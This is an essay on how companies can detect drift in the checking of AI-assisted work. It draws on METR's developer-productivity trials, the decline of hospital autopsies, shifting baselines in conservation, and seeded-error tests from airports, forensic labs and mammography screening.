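To find out whether AI-assisted work is better or worse than unaided work, a company needs people who still do some work unaided, or measurements of unaided work done earlier. Both are getting harder to find. The evaluation group METR ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Developers who would not give up AI

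Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

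Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine learning experts predicting 38%. Only comparison with the tasks done without AI revealed the mistake, because even the people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped. The slowdown itself is a poor guide to later tools. It occurred when people who knew their own large, mature projects extremely well used AI from early 2025.

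METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates of how AI changed the time a task took:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
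| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero change, but METR is more worried about which developers and tasks are missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

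METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks this probably put some people off taking part, but believes developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

Holding tasks back from a trial can distort its result badly. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours unaided, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average saving of 27%. If she submits only the six because she doesn't want to do the other four without AI, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

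METR therefore considers its later estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helped. From talking to participants, it thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it regards the data as very weak evidence of how much more.

Loss of practice could push the estimate the other way. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Someone that out of practice may be slower without AI than she was in 2023, which would make AI seem more helpful than if she were compared with her 2023 self. METR did not measure this effect. "Unaided performance" can mean either what people could do when they routinely worked without AI or what they can do now if it is taken away. A company planning for an outage needs the present figure, but to judge whether its work has got worse over the years it needs the older one, which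 no experiment started today can supply.

Controlled trials may also become more expensive as doing a task without AI takes more and more extra effort, METR (2026) notes in a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. The question was hypothetical, and METR treats the answers as weak evidence, but they suggest that volunteers for a control group will be expensive to recruit.

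### What a missing control group hides

Memory is a poor substitute for a control group. METR asked survey respondents how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 2 times for March 2026 and, in retrospect, 1.3 times for March 2025. The original trial, in which AI slowed developers down, was under way in March 2025. Both results can be true, because the survey concerned value rather than speed and had different participants. But nobody can now check the 1.3 estimate, and the developers in the original trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

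METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about that 40-point error, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate. If so, that would be encouraging, because it would mean that people who know the record judge their own experience more carefully. But the staff may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

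Without a control group, a company can miss an improvement as easily as a decline. Suppose it audits its AI-assisted changes and finds serious bugs in 4% of them. The rate has halved if its developers used to put serious bugs in 8% of their changes when they worked unaided, but doubled if the earlier figure was 2%.

The company needs the old figure to tell whether it lets more errors through than it used to, and whether handing a type of work to AI was a good idea. It doesn't need the figure to decide whether a given check is worth doing.

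### How hospitals lost the autopsy

Medicine has been losing an independent check on its errors for much longer. An autopsy can reveal a disease that a patient's doctors missed, so a hospital that performs many autopsies learns how often its diagnoses are wrong. In the 1950s, American hospitals performed autopsies on about half of the patients who died. *The evolution of postmortem investigation* (Solomon, Gascho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share had fallen to 7.4% by 2020, and puts the British rate at under 1%. In the European Union, the rate fell from 23.8% in 1989 to 10% in 2018, according to *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings in intensive care unit*.

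Families often refuse an autopsy, most commonly because they think they already know the cause of death. Doctors may not ask, and some fear being sued over what an autopsy would show. In 1971 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, stopped requiring a minimum number of autopsies. By 1986 Medicare had stopped paying for them. By 2020 the American Board of Pathology had cut the number a trainee pathologist must perform from 50 to 30.

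Autopsy skills were lost too. Solomon and colleagues describe complaints from experienced pathologists that newly certified colleagues couldn't perform autopsies, even though their jobs required it. Van den Tweel and Wittekind (2015) write in *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* that many medical students never see an autopsy. They find it unsurprising that these students become doctors who doubt the value of autopsies and don't quite believe the error rates that autopsies reveal. This sounds a lot like generational amnesia about a way of checking doctors' work. But it is the impression of two pathologists who want more autopsies, and they did not test it by comparing doctors of different ages.

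Doctors might have been right to do fewer autopsies, since scans and laboratory tests have improved greatly. The best-known evidence is a 2003 meta-analysis by Shojania and colleagues, which combined 53 sets of autopsies from a 40-year period. In the median set, 23.5% of autopsies revealed a major error, meaning a missed diagnosis involving the main cause of death. In 9%, the error had probably affected the patient's outcome.

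The meta-analysis also shows how misleading a shrinking check can be. *Closing the gap*, a paper on reviving hospital autopsies, reports that they have kept turning up major discrepancies in roughly 20% to 30% of cases, despite advanced scans and tests. A reader might conclude that decades of new technology had done nothing for diagnosis. But when hospitals do fewer autopsies, they tend to keep doing them on the puzzling cases, where mistakes are more common. After adjusting for this and for other differences between the sets, Shojania and colleagues estimated that major errors had fallen by 19.4% per decade, which compounds to 58% over four decades. (The confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 33.8% per decade.)

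They also estimated that an American hospital of the time would find major errors in 8.4% of autopsies if it autopsied everyone who died, and in 24.4% if it autopsied only 5%. Out of 1,000 deaths, a hospital that autopsied everyone would find 84 major errors, while one that did 50 autopsies would find about 12. Anyone who took 24.4% as the rate for all deaths would overestimate how often the doctors made major errors by a factor of nearly three.

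The decline of the autopsy made it harder for hospitals to see that their doctors had improved, and it probably hid some losses as well. Solomon and colleagues mention that many hospitals stopped autopsies early in the COVID-19 pandemic for fear of infection, and that some researchers think this delayed understanding of how the disease killed people and how to treat it.

Later studies suggest that the remaining errors are not trivial. Van den Tweel and Wittekind cite a Berlin hospital where 10.7% of autopsies in 2008 revealed a missed diagnosis that would have changed the patient's treatment. An Indian study found a discrepancy rate of 9.3% in 2010. Van den Tweel and Wittekind expect the rate to stay around 10%.

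Doctors' confidence is only a modest guide to where the errors are. Solomon and colleagues report discrepancies in 25% of cases where the doctors were certain of the diagnosis and 54% where they were uncertain. If doctors were certain about 80 of 100 deaths and uncertain about the other 20, then at those rates, autopsies on only the uncertain cases would find about 11 errors and miss 20 among the rest. A company that audits only the AI output its reviewers doubted should expect a similar result.

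Even van den Tweel and Wittekind, who favour autopsies, concede that no study has shown that performing them improves the care of later patients. Hospitals file most autopsy reports as "orphan data" that nobody analyses. They may therefore have given up a check they hardly used, and lost less than the figures suggest.

### Bird reserves where experience made no difference

Shifting baseline research offers some evidence that a profession can do better. Pauly originally worried about experts who set targets, and Jones tested this concern on people who manage and monitor birds in England. Forty-four completed an interview about the nature reserve they worked on most. For each of six species, three declining nationally and three increasing, they estimated how many pairs the reserve had, how many it could hold if staff managed it entirely for that species, and what the target should be.

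Jones then compared pairs of colleagues from the same reserve. On average, the more experienced colleague had first visited it 26 years earlier and the less experienced one 7 years earlier. If the less experienced colleagues had lower baselines, they should have given lower maximums and lower targets for the declining species. Jones found no significant difference in any of the three estimates for any species.

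The sample is too small to settle much. Several people had no colleague in the study to pair with, or one too many, so the comparison rests on 18 pairs. Jones calculated how many pairs were needed for an 80% chance of detecting differences in targets as small as those observed. The number ranged from 65 for the blackcap to 9,600 for the skylark, and Jones estimated that England has only about 250 suitable reserves. Jones concludes that any effect is probably too small to matter in practice. That is reasonable if the observed differences are close to the true ones, but with only 18 pairs they could be far off.

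The question about maximum numbers is also an odd measure of a baseline. It concerns how many skylarks a reserve could hold under ideal management rather than how many it used to have, and a newcomer could work out a good answer from the habitat without knowing any history. Jones compared colleagues' answers with each other rather than with old counts from the reserve, so nobody knows whether the answers were accurate or shared the same mistake.

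Experience did matter in one case, when people ranked the six species by priority. Those with more experience tended to rank the nuthatch higher, although it has become much more common. Jones suggests they remembered when there were fewer nuthatches.

Records could explain why experience otherwise made so little difference. The British Trust for Ornithology publishes national bird counts going back to the 1960s, so a warden who started last year can look up what happened to skylarks before she was born. In the bird surveys described earlier, older members of the public remembered past bird numbers more accurately than younger ones. Professionals did better than the public, perhaps because they could use such records. Jones lists access to data and written records among the likely reasons, along with conversation between colleagues and a strong connection to nature.

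But the study did not test any of these reasons. Every interviewee had access to the same national counts, so there was no group without records to compare them with. They were also keen birdwatchers, and four-fifths watched birds every day. Colleagues on a reserve often set its targets together, which could make their answers agree even if the reserve had no records. A fairer test would compare reserves that have long runs of local counts with reserves that have none, or give the old counts to half of a group of new wardens and then ask the whole group for targets.

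Even in such a well-documented field, much is never written down. One interviewee said, "Things that we think we will remember are never recorded".

### The Dogger Bank, where the records went unused

People have fished the Dogger Bank, an underwater hill in the North Sea, for more than 500 years. It received legal protection in 2012, and the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, which advises the British government, drew up objectives for it. Whitehead and Hare (2025) report in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* that the committee used data from the previous ten years, even though historical records show vast changes since the early nineteenth century.

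Roberts and Plumeridge (2017), in *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome*, pieced together that longer history from old accounts of catches, fishing effort, prices and fish sizes. They found prolonged declines over about two centuries, and argue that relying on recent data led to unambitious targets. By 2012 the bank had lost many of its largest species, including halibut, skates and sturgeon.

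The committee did have records, and nothing suggests they were inaccurate, but they started too late. Ten years of careful surveys that begin after a seabed is depleted will show only its depleted state, and the more professional the surveys look, the less anyone may feel the need to look for older records.

The old records eventually made a difference. Roberts, Thurstan and Scourse (2025), in *Bones, shells and baselines*, write that the historical reconstruction helped conservation groups press for stronger protection, and that a ban on bottom trawling (dragging nets along the seabed) followed in 2022. Roberts also co-wrote the 2017 study, so he is partly describing the influence of his own work, and the campaigners might have won without the reconstruction. Still, the old accounts had existed for generations without affecting policy, and they began to matter after someone compiled them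 and campaigners showed them to the decision-makers.

Policy can also preserve a low baseline, as NASA's paperwork did with O-ring erosion. *Recovering what?*, a paper on British national parks by Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill, uses the term "institutional" shifting baseline syndrome for degraded conditions written into policy and law.

Telling people about the past is not a complete answer either, because information alone often has small, short-lived effects. Soga and Gaston advise combining it with other measures. Gilchrist and colleagues follow that advice and propose, among other measures, basing legally binding targets for the parks on evidence from the distant past. Officials would then have to use that evidence whether or not it persuaded them.

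### What a record of AI-assisted work needs

Taken together, these cases suggest what a company should keep if it wants to know in 2035 whether its standard of trust has drifted:

| Record | What it lets the company work out |
|---|---|
| Dated samples of unaided work | Whether AI-assisted work is better or worse than what it replaced |
| Error rates for each version of each model | Whether the current tool deserves the trust that an earlier one earned |
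| Time spent checking, by type of work | Whether checking fell, and where |
| Defects found later, traced to the original change | Whether reviewers now miss more |
| Past review rules and the reasons for them | Whether the reason for a rule still applies |
| A rule that decisions must consult the rest | Nothing by itself, but without it the other records may sit unread |

The samples of unaided work should be random, because people tend to record what is remarkable. Roberts and colleagues raise this as a standard doubt about historical accounts of the sea, since someone may have described a catch because it was so large. Similarly, a company that saves the five projects it is proudest of from before AI will make all its later work look worse by comparison.

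Part of this record may already exist by accident. Researchers used old photographs of people posing with their catch in Key West to show that the average size of fish landed there fell from 19.9 kg in 1956 to 2.3 kg in 2007. Software companies have a similar record in their version histories, which keep old code along with the dates and often the reviewers' comments. An old comment shows that somebody looked at the code, but not how long they spent on it.

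The samples also have to be large, because errors are fairly rare. If a company audits 200 unaided changes and finds errors in 10, its best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates p₁ and p₂, it needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

changes of each kind. For rates of 5% and 2.5%, that is about 900 unaided changes and 900 AI-assisted ones. If working unaided costs an extra two hours per change at $100 an hour, the unaided sample alone would cost $180,000. Few companies would pay that, but several could share the cost, much as every bird reserve in England can use the same national counts.

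Saving the tasks as well as the results would help. People now choose different work because AI is good at it, as some of METR's developers reported, so comparing unaided work from 2021 with AI-assisted work from 2031 would partly mean comparing different jobs. If the company has kept the original task and the code as it stood that day, it can give the same task to a new tool. It should keep these tasks private, because public code, including the solution, may be in a model's training data.

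Error rates need to be recorded separately for each model version because a long average hides a recent shift. Suppose a tool got 1% of its first 1,000 changes wrong, and then an update raised its error rate to 5%. After another 100 changes, the overall rate would be about 1.4%. The developer in the first section, who should check whenever the rate is above 2.5%, would see no reason to start checking.

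Figures for defects found later are useful only if the company keeps looking for them equally hard. If it halves its auditing, it will find fewer defects in the same code, and if it audits only suspicious changes, the error rate it finds will go up, as happened with autopsies. The simplest protection is to audit a random sample, the same share of all changes every year, including the ones everybody was sure about.

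Rules should be written down with their reasons because circumstances change. Suppose a company's guide requires two people to review any change to its payment system. Without the reason, a manager in 2030 has to guess whether the rule is still needed. If the guide records that the company introduced the rule in 2022 after a single reviewer missed a bug that refunded customers twice, she can check whether an automatic test now catches double refunds. If one does, dropping the second reviewer may be warranted.

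Someone also has to be required to consult the older records. On the Dogger Bank, a separate research project brought the older evidence into the argument, but only after the objectives had been written. A company could require anyone who proposes less checking to set the current figures beside the oldest comparable ones, not just last year's. It shouldn't require them to restore the old level of checking. Roberts and colleagues warn against treating any past state as an absolute baseline, since conditions have always changed, and this applies even more to tools that improve every few months. A manager who has read the 2021 figures and still decides that half as much checking is enough may well be right.

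### Who keeps such records

METR has published the data from both of its developer trials, including hundreds of tasks that experienced programmers did without AI in 2025 and 2026 and the time each one took. The data preserve a record of unaided work by people who had mostly learned their trade before AI, and will become more valuable as such people become scarcer. But they measure speed rather than errors, and in the follow-up trial the developers had already held back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI.

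In its survey, METR also asked people how they review AI's work and what they let it do without asking permission. METR has not yet analysed those answers in detail, but it hopes to repeat the survey with the same people. Repeating it with them would be more useful for studying drift than surveying a new sample each year, because researchers could check whether the people who required a full review in 2026 still did in 2028. Some AI benchmarks also include scores from people working unaided, though on test questions rather than a company's own work.

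No company appears to have published a full set of records of this kind. The best review data so far, from the company that He and colleagues studied and from the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits*, start in early 2024. Most developers in that year's Stack Overflow survey already used AI tools. The early-2024 figures are a convenient baseline, and later reports will probably use them, but some of those reviewers may already have been checking less than they did in 2021. Companies that still have their older version histories can still find out whether their reviewers were checking less.

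## Tests that measure reviewers against a fixed standard

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, a company has to give them work whose errors it already knows. If it repeats the test every year at the same difficulty, it can compare the results without relying on anyone's memory of what reviews used to be like. Old review records can show that people spend less time checking than in 2021, but they rarely show what people missed.

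### Planting errors to find a catch rate

A seeded error is a known error that someone plants in the work to measure a reviewer's catch rate. Suppose a company plants 200 errors among a year's AI-written changes, and its reviewers catch 150 of them. Their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. In the same year they also report 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, then

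errors present = errors found / catch rate = 30 / 0.75 = 40

so about 10 real errors got past them. Allowing for chance in both numbers, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 48. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption about difficulty. If reviewers catch only half of the real errors, there were 60 and they missed 30.

Seeding helps most when reviewers start reporting fewer errors. Suppose they report only 15 real errors the next year:

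| | Real errors found | Seeded errors caught | Estimated real errors present |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 150 of 200 | 40 |
| Second year, if the AI tool improved | 15 | 150 of 200 | 20 |
| Second year, if reviewing got worse | 15 | 75 of 200 | 40 |

Without the seeded errors, the company couldn't tell whether the tool had improved in the second year or reviewers were missing more of its errors. Less checking may be warranted if the tool has improved, but it would make things worse if reviewers are missing more.

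A drop from 75% to 37.5% is easy to detect, but detecting a smaller one takes more seeded errors. By the formula in the previous section, a company needs about 325 a year for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 65%. The company also has to count objections to correct changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for decades. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

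Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these projected threats, shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item.

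So the scores reflect how well people find real threats. But screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real ones, so a screener who scores 90% will probably catch fewer than 90% of real bombs. The software company's estimate of 10 missed errors could be too low for the same reason.

Judging individuals takes a lot of data. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

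kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the study's first six months, a screener's score needed 93 fake threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. It needed 357 to reach 0.9, which is preferable when a score can affect someone's job. A developer who reviews 500 changes a year, 3% of them seeded, would see only 15 seeded errors. If the airport's figures hold for code review, her score would take about six years to reach even 0.7. A company should therefore use such scores to judge its teams or its review process, and be wary of using them to rank people.

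The average score at the airport rose over the four years to above 90%. The airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year, so screeners may have come to recognise them, or they may have become better at finding threats. Buser and colleagues could not tell which. An airport could find out by adding some new images each year and scoring them separately. If screeners improved only on the old images, they were probably recognising them.

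Screeners also say they sometimes spot a fake threat because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 screeners and 600 images. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The odd angles made threats easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing them would only raise the share of fake threats that screeners miss from 11.7% to 12.8%.

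It is less clear whether the fake threats make screeners better at their job. They make threats more common and give screeners feedback, and combining the two reduced the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory. But Buser and colleagues had no comparison group of screeners who worked without fake threats. The method may also cause mistakes, because a screener who learns that a bag contains no fake threat may wrongly assume that it contains no real one.

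### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories have to test their analysts regularly, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. In a 1977 study, laboratories made more errors on samples that looked like routine work than on samples they knew were tests.

The Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping fake cases into its normal work in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff had completed 901 of them by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and had recognised only 51 as tests.

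A perfect record on 901 cases suggests an error rate below about 0.3%, but nearly three-quarters of the cases involved blood and urine samples or seized drugs. The firearms section had completed only 25 cases. Even if its true error rate were 11%, it would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in that many cases.

An answer can also be rated "satisfactory" without being correct. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports a later and larger set of results from that section, in which examiners decided whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. They never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match. But they called the result inconclusive in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer (43%), and the laboratory counted that as satisfactory. The inconclusive rate was 74% when the items came from different guns and 31% when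 they came from the same gun.

"Inconclusive" can be the right answer, and the laboratory had made some of the evidence difficult on purpose. But if declining to decide never counts as a failure, the pass rate will stay at 100% even if examiners decide less and less often. A company that tests code reviewers should separately count reviews that comment on a change without approving or rejecting it, as more than half of the GitHub reviews described earlier did, because they would create the same problem.

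Staff recognized some of the fake cases by odd details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it, and one examiner became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar". The laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a fake case and charges $1 for a wrong guess. This scheme helps the laboratory make better fakes, but it also encourages staff to look for them.

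Some of the tests led to improvements. After staff overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drugs case, the laboratory added another person to check for such requests. It also rewrote its instructions for copying text messages from phones. These changes fixed specific faults, but they don't show that the laboratory's overall error rate fell. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can cut errors by as much as 46%, but they couldn't test that claim because their own data contained no analytical errors.

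The answer key can be wrong too. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

The main cost is labour. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. In 2018, supplies cost about $29,000 for blood tests and little more than $1,100 for all the other sections.

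### The same X-rays for every reader

Britain's breast screening service uses a scheme called PERFORMS to test everyone who reads its mammograms (breast X-rays). Twice a year, readers examine the same 60 cases, which include far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and they know it is a test.

The test scores only weakly predict performance in real screening. Among 452 readers in England, the correlation between cancer detection rates in the test and in real screening was only 0.18. Still, readers with unusually poor scores found fewer cancers in real screening, 7.2 per 1,000 women compared with 7.9 for everyone else.

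Because all readers see the same cases, the scheme can also compare new readers with experienced ones. In an abstract from the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, Yan Chen reports that 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers and 726 experienced readers detected 86%. The new readers were slightly better at recognising cases that needed no further tests (86% against 84%). On the d′ measure described earlier, the new readers score about 1.7 and the experienced ones about 2.1, so the new readers were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. They were also a little more reluctant to call for further tests. These results don't show a difference between cohorts, because the new readers may have caught up after a few years of practice.

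Some evidence suggests that test cases can change how people read. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases designed to reduce needless recalls, in which a woman without cancer has to come back for more tests. Chen, James and colleagues report the results in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023). Among 317 readers who took the tests before and after, the share of test cases they recalled fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, and the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared rose from 83.3% to 88.0%. But the later test may just have been easier, and the abstract gives no figure for missed cancers, which could rise if readers became more reluctant to recall anyone.

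A different training set had nearly the opposite effect. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists trained on test cases with immediate feedback. On the next set, they scored 11.4% higher at detecting cancers but 18.5% lower at clearing healthy cases, and took about as long as before. Again, the two sets contained different cases. Both results suggest that if we train code reviewers with seeded errors and measure only how many they catch, we could miss a change in how often they flag correct code.

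### Planted errors in AI output

Several recent studies have planted errors in AI output, or in work that reviewers thought came from AI. In one, more than 1,300 teachers reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as a person's or AI's. Teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they believed AI had given it, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

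The student work and the errors were the same in both groups, so the label must have caused the difference. This is good evidence of automation bias but not of drift, because the experiment didn't follow the teachers as they got used to AI.

*Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment that comes closer to studying how people adapt. Its 2,784 participants checked figures that AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. For the first three tables, some participants saw only correct suggestions from the AI, while others saw only suggestions with errors. A company could use this design to test whether reviewers become careless in their second week with a new tool if it performs well in the first.

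Teachers can also use planted errors for practice. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course whose AI tool sometimes added small, realistic bugs to the code it gave students, and gave feedback to help them fix the bugs. The analysis covers 2,636 sessions, so planting errors at scale is feasible, at least where no customer depends on the code.

The results of these tests depend heavily on which errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. People may also be worse at noticing omissions, so a company that plants faulty lines of code but never removes a necessary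 safety check may overestimate its reviewers. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything would have scored very well.

Reviewers can also have a low catch rate because they check too little rather than because they lack skill. In the experiment by Lijo described earlier, the AI reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. A company should therefore record what its reviewers looked at as well as what they caught, since telling people to check more is much cheaper than retraining them.

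Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers alone, their AI checker alone, and the two together. In their model, the square of the combined d′ is the sum of the squares of the separate d′ scores, so reviewers with a d′ of 1.65 and a checker with 2.5 should together reach about 3, which means catching 91% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate. If they catch only 85%, the reviewers may be deferring to the checker when they shouldn't, or they and the checker may be noticing the same things. Testing the checker alone on new cases every few months would also reveal whether it had got worse.

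This is a proposal rather than a trial. With 100 faulty changes and 100 correct ones, the 95% confidence interval for d′ extends about half a point on either side of the estimate, so a small decline could easily go unnoticed.

Seeding software with bugs would be moderately expensive. If an engineer takes half an hour to write and test a realistic bug at $100 an hour, and reviewing it takes another $30 of staff time, then 325 bugs a year cost $26,000. The company also needs an automatic block that keeps planted bugs out of the shared code when a reviewer approves them, because otherwise the test would introduce the kind of bugs that reviews are meant to catch.

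To detect drift, a company would need to plant errors in the AI output that professionals review in their everyday work, and measure repeatedly over years how many they catch. None of these studies did this.

### Questions that stay the same

Exam designers have a similar problem. If this year's pupils score higher than last year's, they may know more or the questions may be easier. To tell which, designers reuse some secret questions, known as anchor items.

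Suppose a company tests its new code reviewers in 2026 and again in 2030, and a third of the questions are the same in both years:

| | Shared questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits in 2026 | 70% correct | 60% correct |
| Recruits in 2030 | 62% correct | 70% correct |

The 2030 recruits have a higher total but did worse on the questions both groups answered, so the other questions must have become easier.

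The United States has reused questions in its long-term trend assessment since the early 1970s. It tests samples of children aged 9, 13 and 17, so it compares cohorts at the same age. The average maths score of nine-year-olds fell by 7 points between 2020 and 2022. In England, a sample of pupils has taken the National Reference Test in English and maths shortly before their GCSE exams every year since 2017, except in 2021 because of the pandemic. The questions stay largely the same, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, can use the results to judge whether a year group deserves more high grades.

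Small changes in how people take a test can spoil comparisons with earlier results. In 1986, reading scores in the US national assessment fell implausibly far among 9- and 17-year-olds. Researchers later traced much of the drop to changes in the test booklets, including the order and timing of the questions. A company that retested reviewers on the same code, but with a new screen and a shorter deadline, could mistake the effects of those changes for a change in the reviewers.

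Graders' standards can change too, so the US assessment has its graders rescore some answers from earlier years and compares the new scores with the originals. A company could do this with old code. Suppose its reviewers rejected 30 of 100 changes in 2026. In 2030 it mixes the same 100 into its reviewers' normal work without telling them, and they reject 18. They approve 15 that the earlier reviewers rejected, and reject 3 that the earlier reviewers approved. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, so reviewers have almost certainly become more lenient.

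That is drift if the 15 changes contained bugs that would still matter. If the earlier reviewers had objected to untidy formatting that a tool now fixes automatically, their successors are right to let it through. The company can usually tell which it was, because by 2030 it knows a good deal about what was wrong with code from 2026.

Anchor items and re-marking are ways of measuring standards, and I know of no trial showing that either raises them.

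Ofqual can hold grades steady because it has the power to change them, and a company would need someone with the authority to act on the results. People can game these tests by sharing the questions, and they may not try hard if nothing depends on the score. A reviewer might also paste an old public change into a model that was trained on the fix, which is another reason to keep test code private. The cost is mostly reviewers' time. Having five people each re-mark 100 old changes at $30 a review would cost $15,000.

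Anchor items could also help compare cohorts. If a company gives the same test to each year's recruits after two years in the job, differences in length of service can't explain a change in the scores. A change that affects everyone, such as a heavier workload, could still explain it, so the company should test some veterans at the same time.

### Which humans, and under what conditions

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a task, used as a comparison for AI. If an AI scores above the baseline, a company may use that as a reason to check its output less. But the baseline depends on who the people were and how they worked. Suppose an AI tool finds 70% of the bugs in a test. Developers who get ten minutes per change and can't run the code find 55%, while developers who get an hour and can run it find 80%. Whether the tool scores better than people depends on which group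 the company uses as the baseline.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in a 2025 paper calling for more rigour and transparency, and provided a checklist for reporting them. For a baseline that has to remain useful for years, these details matter most:

| What to record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Who took part, how the researchers recruited them and when they trained | A 2030 group may have learned the job with AI |
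| Time allowed and time used | People find more errors when they have longer to look |
| Tools, including any AI | "Unaided" may have meant with or without a search engine |
| Pay and any bonus for accuracy | People who earn nothing for accuracy may not try hard |
| Exact tasks, instructions and scoring | A later group has to take the same test |

PERFORMS has produced an unusually good baseline, more or less by accident. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that in 2023 an AI system read 600 test cases that British readers had already examined in routine quality checks between 2012 and 2023. The readers were professionals taking a compulsory test, not volunteers recruited to compete with a machine. But they knew that no patient depended on their answers, and the test contained far more cancers than they would normally see.

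A baseline only measures performance, and nothing suggests that publishing one makes people check more carefully. A vendor can also easily manipulate a baseline to make its AI look better, by choosing inexperienced people, rushing them or giving the AI several attempts. Good baselines are expensive too. Having five experts each do 50 two-hour tasks at $150 an hour costs $75,000. Archived work done without AI can supply part of a baseline more cheaply if the company knows how long the work took and what was wrong with it.

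### When a fixed test wears out

A test that never changes eventually stops measuring skill reliably. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies widely used to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score could come from memory rather than skill. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions.

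Tests of people can become less useful in similar ways. Airport screeners may learn to recognise the fake bombs, and once most screeners score above 90%, the test can no longer distinguish good screeners from excellent ones. But if the whole test were replaced at once, new scores could not be compared with old ones.

The usual solution is to run the old and new tests together for a while. When the US long-term trend assessment changed its format in 2004, its administrators randomly assigned students to either the old version or the new one. The difference between the two groups' scores showed the effect of the format change.

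Suppose a company's reviewers take an old test and a harder new one in the same month, and average 90% on the old test and 70% on the new one. If they average 65% on the new test a year later, the company knows that they have got worse by 5 points, not 25. The reviewers need to take both tests together before the old one is badly compromised. If they have already memorised half of its answers, the 20-point gap will reflect their memory as well as the difference in difficulty.

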